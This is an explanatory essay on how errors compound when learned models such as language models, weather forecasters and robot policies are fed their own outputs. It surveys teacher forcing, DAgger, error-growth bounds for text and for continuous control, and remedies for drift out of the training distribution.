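# Feeding a Learned Model's Outputs Back as Inputs: Drift Out of the Training Distribution and Ways to Limit It

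## What happens when a model runs on its own outputs

A generative model is a program that has learned from recorded examples to produce more of the same kind of thing, such as the next word of a text or the weather six hours from now. Most of these models work one step at a time, so to get a whole essay or a ten-day forecast, the software around the model feeds each output back in and runs the model again. Any arrangement in which a model's outputs become part of its later inputs is a loop. Loops are risky because the model learned from real data, and its outputs always differ from real data by small errors. After enough steps, its inputs may resemble nothing in its training. The usual tests measure accuracy on real inputs, so they give little idea of how accurate the model is on such unfamiliar ones.

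A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. If the model writes a wrong number in the second line of a calculation, that number therefore stays in the input for every later line.

AIFS, a learned weather model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), also takes its own outputs as inputs. According to *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026), the model uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. To forecast later times, it uses its own predictions, and from the third step on, both input states are predictions. Version 2, which ECMWF brought into service on 12 May 2026, forecasts 15 days ahead, or 60 steps.

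A robot's policy is the function that turns camera images and other sensor readings into motor commands. Those commands affect the policy's later inputs indirectly, because moving the arm changes what the camera shows next. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that an early error may bring the robot to a state that the human demonstrator rarely visited, where another error is more likely.

The three cases differ in how much new information comes from outside the model. A rollout is a loop that runs for many steps on the model's own outputs with no new information, and the number of steps is its horizon, written T. A 15-day AIFS forecast is a rollout with T = 60. ECMWF starts a new one four times a day from its latest analysis, an estimate of the actual weather based on observations. Each new analysis is an outside correction, meaning information that enters the loop but was not produced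 by the model. A language model working through a problem alone is in a rollout until a person replies or a program returns a test result. The robot gets an outside correction with every camera frame, so its loop is not a rollout. Its errors can still accumulate, because the image shows where the arm is but not what to do there.

### Training on the true history

Developers usually train such models by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each item from the true history rather than from its own earlier outputs. The term dates back to at least 1988, when Pearlmutter used it in *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*. The practice is still common in models that step a simulation forward, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2026), a paper on regional climate simulation.

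Teacher forcing is useful because a model's own outputs are close to random early in training, and there is little to learn from continuing nonsense. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained an image captioning network only on its own previous words. It scored 11.2 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, compared with 28.8 for the same network trained with teacher forcing.

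Teacher forcing creates a mismatch between training and use. The model's training distribution, the spread of inputs it trained on, contains only histories free of the model's own mistakes, but in use its inputs include those mistakes. Bengio and colleagues warned that one wrong choice can take the model outside its training distribution, where further bad choices easily follow.

The clearest early case is ALVINN, a small network described in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. It learned to steer a van from about five minutes of a person's driving. This is behavior cloning, learning to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings had no examples of the van returning from the edge, which the network would need after its first steering error. Pomerleau used software to create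 the missing examples. From each camera image, it made 14 more in which the van appeared up to 1.75 metres to the left or right, each with a corrected steering direction. The trained network drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour. This method relied on geometry to calculate the right steering direction for a shifted van, and there is no comparable formula for finding the right next line of a half-finished proof with a mistake in it.

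Testing on recorded data cannot reveal this gap, because the recordings are missing the same states as the training data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a policy can imitate its demonstrations closely and still fail when it runs.

Language models that learn from another model's text are in a similar position. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions a novice rarely reaches. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measures the difference on 1,000 held-out examples with answers longer than 100 tokens, summing the distance between a student model's probabilities and its teacher's at each token. The sum was larger when the student continued its own text than when it continued the true text, and the gap widened with length. This is limited evidence for runaway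 error, because the gap between the sums would widen even if each token were worse by the same fixed amount, and the teacher may be unreliable on the student's odd text.

Sometimes the drift shows up as visible repetition. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to models that write out long chains of reasoning, and counted answers in which the same run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. When the models always picked the most probable token, a small student model looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the larger teacher model whose text it had learned from. A perfect copy would have looped no more often than the teacher, so the excess points to errors in what the student learned. The repetition also becomes more probable the longer it continues, so high confidence here is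 a symptom of looping. Picking tokens more randomly mostly removes the repetition, but the student's answers remain longer than the teacher's.

In weather models, the mismatch can exist from the first step without being visible. Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, trained a simple classifier to tell real weather states from a model's one-step predictions. It was right almost every time, although the maps looked alike. The statistical distance between predicted and real states then grew from 0.007 at six hours to 1.105 at seven days. Forecast error grows over the same week, but that alone doesn't show that the mismatch causes it. Better evidence that the mismatch does harm is that seven-day errors in four main variables fell by 12 to 14% when Cai and Lin trained the model further on its own one-step predictions, with the true next state as the target.

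Many current systems are trained on their own outputs as well as by teacher forcing. Earlier, Bengio and colleagues raised their caption score from 28.8 to 30.6 by feeding the model a mix of correct words and its own, with more of its own as training went on. AIFS version 1.1 was trained for 260,000 training steps on single-step prediction and then for about 7,900 on forecasting from its own predictions, at first one forecast step ahead and eventually 12. Language models can be trained in a similar way through on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and a stronger teacher model scores every token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it. These methods widen the training distribution to include some of the model's own mistakes, but not all of them. For example, a ten-day AIFS forecast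 takes 40 forecast steps, but version 1.1 was trained on at most 12.

### "Closed loop" and model collapse

The phrase "closed loop" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. In control engineering, as IEEE's *Closed Loop Systems* defines it, a closed-loop system measures its own output, compares the measurement with a target and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. An open-loop system applies its inputs without observing the result. MathWorks' *Multistep Neural Network Prediction*, a guide to widely used engineering software, calls a network closed-loop when it uses its own predictions as inputs in place of measurements. In the guide's example, a network modelling a magnetic levitation device runs for 20 steps on known values (open loop) and then for 20 on its own outputs (closed loop). A weather forecast running on its own predictions is therefore closed-loop to a MathWorks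 user and open-loop to a control engineer. The terms "rollout", for feeding back predictions, and "outside correction", for feeding back measurements, avoid this ambiguity.

Model collapse is a different problem, in which each model's outputs become training data for the next. Without enough fresh human data, successive models can degenerate, for instance by producing an ever narrower range of outputs. In a rollout, the model stays fixed and only its inputs change, so drift can start within a single run, and clearing the input ends it.

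### A worked illustration

A little arithmetic shows why some loops settle down and others run away. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let the error be the distance between the model's state and the true one, and suppose that

error next = a × error now + d

Here a is the share of the current error that carries over to the next step, and d is the new error each step adds. The example uses d = 0.01, starts with no error and runs for 100 steps.

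With a = 0.9, a tenth of the existing error fades at every step, so the total levels off near 0.1, where the error added at each step equals the amount that fades. With a = 1, nothing fades, and the hundred small errors add up to 1. With a = 1.1, each error grows by a tenth at every later step, and the total passes 1,000. The term "compounding error" refers to cases like the last one, where a rollout ends with more error than the sum of the model's one-step errors on real data.

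So far the model has been equally good everywhere. Now let it get worse as it moves away from its training data, so that the fresh error is d = 0.01 + k × error. Substituting this into the first equation gives

error next = (a + k) × error now + 0.01

The error now levels off only if a + k is below 1. If the process damps errors with a = 0.9, the total still levels off when k = 0.05, but at 0.2 instead of 0.1. When k = 0.15, it diverges.

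| a | k | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 26 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 1,378 |

Leaving the training distribution adds this feedback, in which error moves the input and the moved input produces more error. A one-step test on real data measures the 0.01 but not k, so the models that end at 0.20 and at 26 would get the same score. A short trial also helps little, since all five errors are within a factor of three after ten steps. Better one-step accuracy does not stop a loop from diverging. If a + k = 1.05, halving the fresh error gives about 14 more steps before the error reaches the same size. An outside correction that reset the error to zero every ten steps would be far more effective, keeping the error in that same loop below 0.13 for as long as it ran.

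Cai and Lin derive the same equation for weather, with matrices in place of single numbers. The matrix that replaces a describes how the real atmosphere stretches or shrinks a small difference, and the one that replaces k describes how the model's error changes as its input changes. With matrices, an error can shrink in one direction and grow in another, and the model's effect can offset the atmosphere's or add to it. Some differences grow in chaotic weather regardless of the model, so even a perfect model would magnify small errors in its starting measurements.

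The equation holds only while errors are small. A forecast error of realistic starting size can't grow 1,378-fold, because two weather maps can differ only so much. For continuous motion, the condition that errors fade corresponds to what control theorists call stability, meaning that the effect of a small disturbance dies away. Text has no obvious measure of distance between a right state and a wrong one, so proofs about text mostly count mistakes.

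In a real loop, we don't know a and k in advance. We would want to know when drift grows instead of levelling off, whether the model can detect that it has drifted, and what limits the drift.

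## Proofs about error growth in text and other discrete sequences

The best-known argument that errors must compound in text is one line of algebra. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Yann LeCun showed this formula at a New York University seminar to argue that models which write token by token are doomed, on a slide quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the probability of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1%, and about every 700 when e is 0.1%. Even at the lower rate, a 2,000-token answer would be right only 14% of the time.

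The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. The slide states that errors are independent, which LeCun called a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). A hypothetical example shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all questions and errs with probability 2% per token on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1% per token, but it gets 57% of its 100-token answers right, while the formula gives 37%. At 1,000 tokens, it gets half of its answers right, while the formula gives 0.004%.

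The formula also assumes that a text can never recover from a wrong token. Fridman asked LeCun whether the process might correct itself, and Miranda suggests modeling this with a simple chain of two states, on track and off track. Suppose the text goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token and, once off, returns with probability 0.09. The shares stop changing when 0.01 × (share on track) equals 0.09 × (share off track), which happens at 90% on track. If the text starts on track, the chance that it is on track after n tokens is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^n. That is 93% after ten tokens and 90% after a hundred, and it stays at about 90% for longer texts.

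A text can be on track at the end even if it went off track earlier, and the chance of writing 100 tokens without a slip is 37% in this chain too. Someone who wants the answer to a maths problem may not mind a wrong line that the model later withdraws, but a program with a wrong line left in it may not run. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes correct a mistaken result, so a longer answer can be more likely to end correctly. LeCun's definition allows for this, since an answer with a slip that the model can still retract has not left the set of correct answers. But e is then the rate of only those slips that can't be repaired, and there is no reason to expect it to be close to the ordinary error rate.

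The return probability presumably depends on the kind of text. Forum posts often contain small slips followed by sensible sentences, so a model can learn from them how to continue after a slip. Published proofs offer fewer such examples because most of their errors have been edited out. An outside checker can also help a model recover. Miranda gives the example of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, which lets a model back up and try again after a rejected step. Miranda proposes testing whether (1 − e)^n or the two-state chain better fits the success rates of such systems.

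### The quadratic bound

The standard bound on compounding error comes from research on behavior cloning, where Ross and Bagnell proved it in 2010. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates it. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the learned policy disagrees with the expert with average probability ε per step in the states the expert visits.

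Until its first disagreement, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states where ε applies. Adding up the chances over T steps, the probability that it has disagreed by any given step is at most Tε. After a disagreement we assume the worst, that every remaining step costs the full 1. The extra cost at each step is therefore at most Tε, and over T steps

cost(policy) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε

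If someone put the policy back on the expert's path after every step, it would make only Tε mistakes on average. Feeding back its own choices can therefore multiply the average number of mistakes by as much as T.

One might suspect that the worst case never happens. Kääriäinen (2006) found a sequence prediction problem where it nearly does. Ross and colleagues give the formula: a predictor with error rate ε on true histories can make an expected

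T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

mistakes when it runs on its own outputs. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this comes to 50 − 45.77 + 0.5, or about 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 when the true history is supplied.

We get the same formula from a sequence of zeros and ones in which each value depends on the one before. One slip makes every later value wrong until a second slip flips the sequence back, so in the two-state chain the probability of returning is 0.001, no higher than the probability of leaving.

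| Steps | Mistakes with the true history | Mistakes on its own outputs | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Between 10 and 100 steps, the number of mistakes grows almost as the square of the sequence length. After that it grows more slowly, because even a bit that carries no information about the correct sequence is right half the time.

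### DAgger and recoverability

The quadratic bound is so pessimistic because the policy has never learned what to do after a mistake of its own. Pomerleau's shifted road images supplied that lesson for steering, but only because geometry gave the right answer. Ross and colleagues proposed asking the expert instead. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
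2. The trained policy performs the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. For every state the policy visited, the expert says which action was right.
4. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains again on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, the learner keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds the expert can control some of the steps, since a poor policy leads to states that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learned policy full control after the first round often worked best.

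The guarantee for DAgger uses an ε measured in the states that the policy itself visits. To derive it, imagine that the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Raising t by one changes a single action. If the policy would have chosen the same action as the expert, nothing changes, and if not, the cost rises by at most some amount u. After T such changes the policy is acting alone, and each change had an average probability ε of making a difference, so

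cost(policy) ≤ cost(expert) + uTε

Here u is the recoverability of the task, the most that one wrong step can add to the total error if an expert takes over right after it. If a good driver needs three steps to bring the car back to its lane, u is about 3, and with T = 100 and ε = 0.001 the bound is 0.3. If the road runs along a cliff, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again. Since u depends on the task and the expert's skill, training the learner doesn't change it.

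Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly uT rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies meets this bound up to a constant. The ε in the theorem is the lowest average error that any single policy available to the learner could have achieved on all the states collected. It can be much larger than the error on the states the expert visits, because the collection also includes the states that earlier policies reached through their mistakes. The theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss, which neural network training generally doesn't have.

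There is some evidence that u is well below its maximum for language-model agents. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) studies on-policy distillation by taking states from late in a student model's attempts, where student and teacher disagreed most, and letting the teacher act from there. These states were supposed to be beyond the teacher, but it could still finish tasks from them and did better than the student from the same states in every environment. Compounding error is thus an incomplete explanation of what goes wrong in this kind of training.

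*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the algorithm to software engineering. The student and teacher take turns acting within one attempt, and the teacher supplies the right action at every step. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, this method beat the strongest alternative training method by 3.9 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 3.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains are useful, but the results don't show how much comes from learning to recover and how much from having more relevant examples.

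### How many demonstrations it takes

The T²ε bound applies to a policy with a given error rate ε. It doesn't specify what error rate training will produce, and a policy that does badly in theory may be one that no sensible training method would choose. For example, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that behavior cloning perfectly learns the task in Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic cost from a single demonstration.

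Rajaraman and colleagues therefore ask how well any method can do with N demonstrations. They consider tasks with S states, where the right action in a given state may change from step to step. In the worst case, every method falls short of the expert by at least an amount proportional to ST²/N. Behavior cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state at a given step.

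The lower bound holds even if the learner can query the expert during N attempts of its own, as in DAgger. Some states do not come up in those attempts, and there the learner can only guess. Rajaraman and colleagues construct a task in which a wrong guess ruins the rest of the run. The bound is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because in such a task u is about as large as T. Querying the expert can still help a great deal when mistakes are easy to correct.

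They also show that the learner can do better if it knows exactly how actions lead to new states. With a deterministic expert, the shortfall can grow as T^1.5 instead of T². In text we always know this, since the next state is the old text plus one token. But S would be the number of possible texts, which makes the bound useless. A theory of language models therefore needs another way to measure how much there is to learn.

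Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use the number of policies that training can choose from, written |Π|. They study behavior cloning with log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's actual action, summed over all steps. Language models train on the same quantity. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ,

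shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward for one run and n is the number of demonstrations. T does not appear. With a million candidate policies, R = 1, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most about 0.015, whether the task takes a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

The result depends on three conditions. One of the candidate policies must be the expert's policy exactly, which theorists call realizability. The total reward must have a fixed cap, as it does when a grader marks a whole answer right or wrong. And the policy must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, because otherwise ln|Π| grows with T. Relaxing the last two brings the horizon back:

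| Growth of the shortfall with T | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward capped | none | proportional to T |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step | proportional to T | proportional to T² |

The proof avoids the quadratic bound by using the probability that a run contains any disagreement with the expert. If the expert is deterministic, this probability is the same on the policy's runs as on the expert's, so we can measure it directly from the expert's recordings. The loss on a run with any disagreement is at most R.

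In the example with T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a policy that errs at random once in 1,000 steps disagrees with the expert somewhere in about a tenth of all 100-step demonstrations. A few dozen demonstrations would usually include such a disagreement, and training would then select a candidate that fits them all. Policies that fit every demonstration can still have a high error rate, but the older analysis missed that their errors must be concentrated in rare runs, where they do less harm than the T²ε calculation implies.

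Text usually has many acceptable continuations, so its "expert" is random. Foster and colleagues prove a weaker result for random experts, in which the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The shortfall still does not depend on T when total reward is capped, but if every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as T². Querying the expert does not remove this worst case either.

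The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of reward, which can differ between theory and practice. *Projected Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on corrected versions of its own answers. Its bound on drift is linear in T if each correction changes only a few tokens, and quadratic if each changes nearly all of them. The proof uses a reward for every token, but the experiments check only the final answer. The paper notes that its bound is informative only when the drift per token is small.

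Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but the second move can easily correct a bad first one. A behavior-cloning learner must master the first move, while DAgger learns the correction from a few attempts. They admit the example is contrived, but such an advantage could well occur in real tasks.

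Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to imitate other networks of the same design, which ensured realizability. They scaled the reward so that the expert's average was at most 1 at any length. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, increasing the horizon from 50 to 500 steps barely changed the shortfall. In the Atari game Beamrider, results improved slightly with longer runs, probably because each demonstration contains more examples. In a simple driving game, results got slightly worse with longer runs.

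The text experiment is the least encouraging. A small GPT-2-style network had to close nested brackets in the right order, and its shortfall grew with the number of brackets. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, which requires the network to represent a more complex rule. As evidence, they show that a measure of the size of the expert's weights also grew, and that it grew much less in the driving game. The result is compatible with their theorem, but it means that sharing parameters does not prevent this growth when longer tasks require more knowledge.

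### When no candidate is exactly right

Realizability is doubtful for most language models, since no finite network reproduces the process that generated the text of the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this case, called misspecification. They measure the distance between two distributions over whole sequences with squared Hellinger distance, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. Training satisfies a guarantee of the form

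distance of trained model ≤ C × distance of best candidate + sampling error

Enough data eliminates the sampling error but not the approximation factor C, which measures how much worse the trained model can be than the best one available.

For ordinary next-token training, C grows at least in proportion to T. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the best candidate has squared distance ε² from the truth, but training selects one whose squared distance is about Tε², up to a limit. If the best candidate's distance is 0.01, it loses at most 0.01 on a quality score between 0 and 1. Over 1,000 tokens, the selected model's distance could be 0.32, ignoring constants. In the worst case C is infinite, because log loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives to something that occurs approaches zero, even if the model is otherwise excellent.

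Modified training can remove the infinite cases. For example, if a teacher's probabilities are available, the loss can mix a little of them into the student's. But Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that adds up separate losses for each token has C at least proportional to T, which is the "next-token prediction barrier" of their title. This result is limited because the proof uses models with separate parameters for each step, unlike real language models. The best candidate in the proof also has a squared distance of only 2^(−T), so even T times that is negligible for long sequences. The example for ordinary log loss is more worrying in practice because the resulting error can be large.

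The data contain enough information to do better. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, compares candidates by the probabilities they assign to whole sequences and limits how much any one sequence can count. Rohatgi and colleagues show that it achieves a constant C, whatever the horizon. But it requires searching for the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large models.

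Even for a simple family of models with fixed features and learned weights, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor, assuming that learning parities with noise is hard. (The task is to recover a hidden selection of bits from noisy examples of whether their sum is odd or even, and cryptographers rely on its difficulty.) A factor like the square root of T remains possible. When there are only two possible tokens, their efficient method learns blocks of K tokens together and reduces the factor to about T/K, but the computation it needs rises steeply with K.

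Some of this growth depends on the choice of distance. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra log loss of a model compared with the true process. The KL divergence for a whole sequence equals the sum of the expected divergences for each token given the true history, and next-token training tries to minimize this sum. C under KL stays close to 1 at every horizon if there is a limit on how badly any candidate can underestimate a token's probability. The sampling error now grows in proportion to T, but more data can reduce it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the growth of C found by Rohatgi and colleagues is an artifact of Hellinger distance.

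They are right about the factor, but the quantity it multiplies usually grows with sequence length, because a model has more chances to make errors in a longer sequence. Suppose the best candidate has a KL divergence of 0.001 per token. Xu and colleagues' guarantee limits the loss in a quality score between 0 and 1 to the square root of half the total divergence. This limit is 0.22 for 100 tokens, but for 2,000 tokens it is 1, the largest loss possible. Changing the measure therefore changes where the horizon appears in the mathematics, but long outputs from an imperfect model still lack a useful guarantee.

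Exact imitation may also be unnecessary. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a proof by Viano and colleagues (2026) that efficient imitation is possible when the learner can represent how good each action would be for the expert, even if it cannot represent the expert's policy.

### Experts that make mistakes

On-policy training also helps when teacher and student have the same architecture, which misspecification does not explain. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because the teacher is often noisy. In the paper's model, the teacher follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts according to some noise. The student has access only to this noisy teacher, but the goal is to match the good policy.

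For a student that learns only from recordings, the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with T. Only a share (1 − η)^T of the demonstrations is free of noise, which has the same form as the earlier formula (1 − e)^n. With η = 0.2 and 31 steps, that share is about one in a thousand. If the student can instead ask the noisy teacher about states from its own runs, each answer gives new, noisy evidence about what to do in a state the student reaches, and the teacher's earlier errors no longer determine which states those are. When the noise is known, the number of rounds needs to grow only with T². When the good policy is deterministic and the noise is moderate, it need not grow with T.

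Sriraman and colleagues tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Their on-policy method was about as good as the alternatives with a clean teacher and much better with a noisy one. For GSM-8K they created the noise by raising the teacher's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, from 1 to 4. Few people would train on text that random, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary distillation.

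### What the dispute turns on

People who argue from (1 − e)^n that errors must compound assume that mistakes are permanent and that the chance of making one does not fall as the answer gets longer. The T²ε bound needs neither assumption, but it describes the worst outcome for a given error rate, and errors can do far less harm in a task with a low u. Foster and colleagues make the strongest argument against inevitable compounding, but it holds only if the learner can represent the expert exactly, the reward is capped, parameters are shared and, as Sriraman and colleagues show, the expert's behavior is worth copying in full.

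A student distilled from a clean teacher of the same design may come close to meeting these conditions, but a model trained on internet text does not, because that text is too varied to represent exactly and contains many errors. For such a model, the theorems allow errors to compound but don't prove that they do, and none of the theorems gives a value of e or u for a real system.

The two sides also partly address different questions, since LeCun's formula concerns whether an answer is correct, whereas the horizon-free results concern how much worse the learner does than its expert. If people make more mistakes in long proofs than in short ones, a perfect imitator will too, but it will do no worse than they do. All these proofs about error growth also rely on telling whether two actions are the same, which is easy for tokens and button presses but not for steering angles, where even a very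 good copy is always slightly off.

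## Proofs about error growth in continuous motion

If an expert turns a steering wheel by 12.4 degrees and a learned policy turns it by 12.4001, the policy's action counts as an error when only exact matches are correct. For steering angles or joint torques, the error probability ε in the bound T²ε is therefore close to 1 even for an excellent policy, so the bound doesn't rule out any outcome.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner given n exact samples of an unknown function whose slope never exceeds 1. The learner's typical error can shrink to about 1/n, but in the worst case it still gets the exact value wrong with probability 1, however large n is. The horizon-free results for log loss also fail, because with a deterministic expert they depend on the probability of an exact match.

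Some robot policies round each action to the nearest of a fixed set of values and predict those values as tokens. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and nearby states give almost the same probabilities for each action. For the second condition, it is not enough that a small change in state causes a small change in action. Rounding makes the counting possible again, but we still need to know how the system responds to small errors.

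### What stability means

Take two copies of a system, start them in slightly different states x and x′, and feed them slightly different actions u and u′. The system is exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for all starting states and all sequences of actions,

|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ C ρ^t |x(1) − x′(1)| + C × Σ ρ^(t−k) |u(k) − u′(k)|

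where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t. The first term is the effect of the different starts, which fades by a factor ρ per step. The second adds up the effects of all the differences in action, with older ones counting for less. "Incremental" means that the definition compares two runs with each other, and "input-to-state" that it limits how far different inputs can drive the states apart. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and an action difference of 0.01 at every step, two runs from the same start never get further apart than 0.1.

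A system can be stable on its own (open-loop stable), meaning that the inequality holds for actions fixed in advance. It can also be stable under a particular policy (closed-loop stable), where the policy's reactions count as part of the system and u is a disturbance added to the policy's actions. For example, a quadcopter is unstable on its own but stable under a good pilot.

If the system is stable under the learned policy, errors compound only to a limited extent. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the extra loss over a run is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the sum of the policy's one-step errors on the expert's states, where L limits how steeply the policy's action changes with the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, that factor is 30 for a run of any length. But the demonstrations come from a system running under the expert, and a system that is stable under the expert may be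 unstable under a close copy.

### The exponential lower bound

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns tasks that look easy. The system is stable both on its own and under the expert, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the demonstrations contain no noise. They construct a family of such tasks in which a learner can get its error on the expert's states down to about ε. Yet for any method that produces "simple" policies, at least one task in the family leads to an execution error of at least

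min(1.05^T × ε, 1/(ML²))

up to constants. M limits how sharply the policy can bend. A policy is simple if its average action varies smoothly with the current state and any randomness is the same in every state. An ordinary neural network trained to minimize squared error usually fits this description, with or without fixed Gaussian noise added to its output.

The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If ε falls in proportion to 1/n, a task 100 steps longer needs about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep the same bound. The theorem covers every way of using the recordings, including reinforcement learning from recorded data with a known cost function. It does not cover learners that can practise on the system or question the expert, as in DAgger. It also depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to actions, because a learner that knew this could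 reject every policy that would make the system unstable.

If the system is allowed to be unstable on its own, the factor becomes 2^T for every kind of policy, including those with memory. The proof requires a high-dimensional state, with at least 43 dimensions for a horizon of 100.

### Two systems that the data cannot tell apart

The proof centers on a pair of systems, each with two state variables. In the version below, the construction's free parameter is 0.2.

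| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x₁ | 1.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁ | −0.95x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁ |
| Next x₂ | −0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₂ | 0.6x₂ + u₂ |
| Expert's u₁ | −1.2x₁ − 0.3x₂ | 0.95x₁ − 0.3x₂ |
| Expert's u₂ | 0.3x₁ | 0 |

Both systems return to zero without control input. Under its own expert, each sends x₁ to zero in one step and shrinks x₂ by 40% per step. The demonstrations near zero all start with x₁ = 0, so x₁ stays at zero and the recordings from A and B are identical. They show that u₁ = −0.3x₂, but not what the expert would do if x₁ were not zero, in which case the two experts would push in opposite directions. Either expert, placed in the other's system, would multiply the size of x₁ by 2.15 at every step.

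The learner has to fill this gap with some rule u₁ = ax₁ − 0.3x₂. The next x₁ is then (1.2 + a)x₁ in system A and (a − 0.95)x₁ in system B. Errors shrink in A only if a lies between −2.2 and −0.2, and in B only if it lies between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, so every choice of a makes at least one system unstable. The best compromise, a = −0.125, multiplies the size of the error by 1.075 per step in both systems, or by nearly 1,400 over 100 steps.

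System A is stable when left alone because a positive x₁ pushes x₂ down, and x₂ then pulls x₁ back. The expert cancels this effect of x₂ on x₁ and corrects x₁ directly instead. The recordings show the cancellation but not the correction, so the learner copies only the cancellation, which is why a = 0 fails. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert's visible response to x₂.

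The error in x₁ comes from the learner's first action. Half of the demonstrations start in a different region, where the expert's first action takes the state exactly to zero. That action follows a curved function that finite data cannot fully determine, so the learner ends up with a small nonzero x₁, which no demonstration shows how to correct. Any smooth policy is approximately linear near zero, so the calculation above applies.

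### When doing nothing beats imitation

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-dimensional version of system A with 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. They measured how far the state strayed in the x₁ direction, where the expert stays at zero. During training with ordinary behavior cloning, the policy's error on held-out expert data fell while its error in execution rose. Picking the checkpoint with the best validation score would therefore have meant picking a worse policy.

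Random actions and no action at all gave larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate because the system is stable on its own. Both ended up better than every learned policy, which shows that the learned reactions were causing the divergence. Random actions are still not a good way to do the task, since the measure ignores whether the policy copied the expert's handling of x₂.

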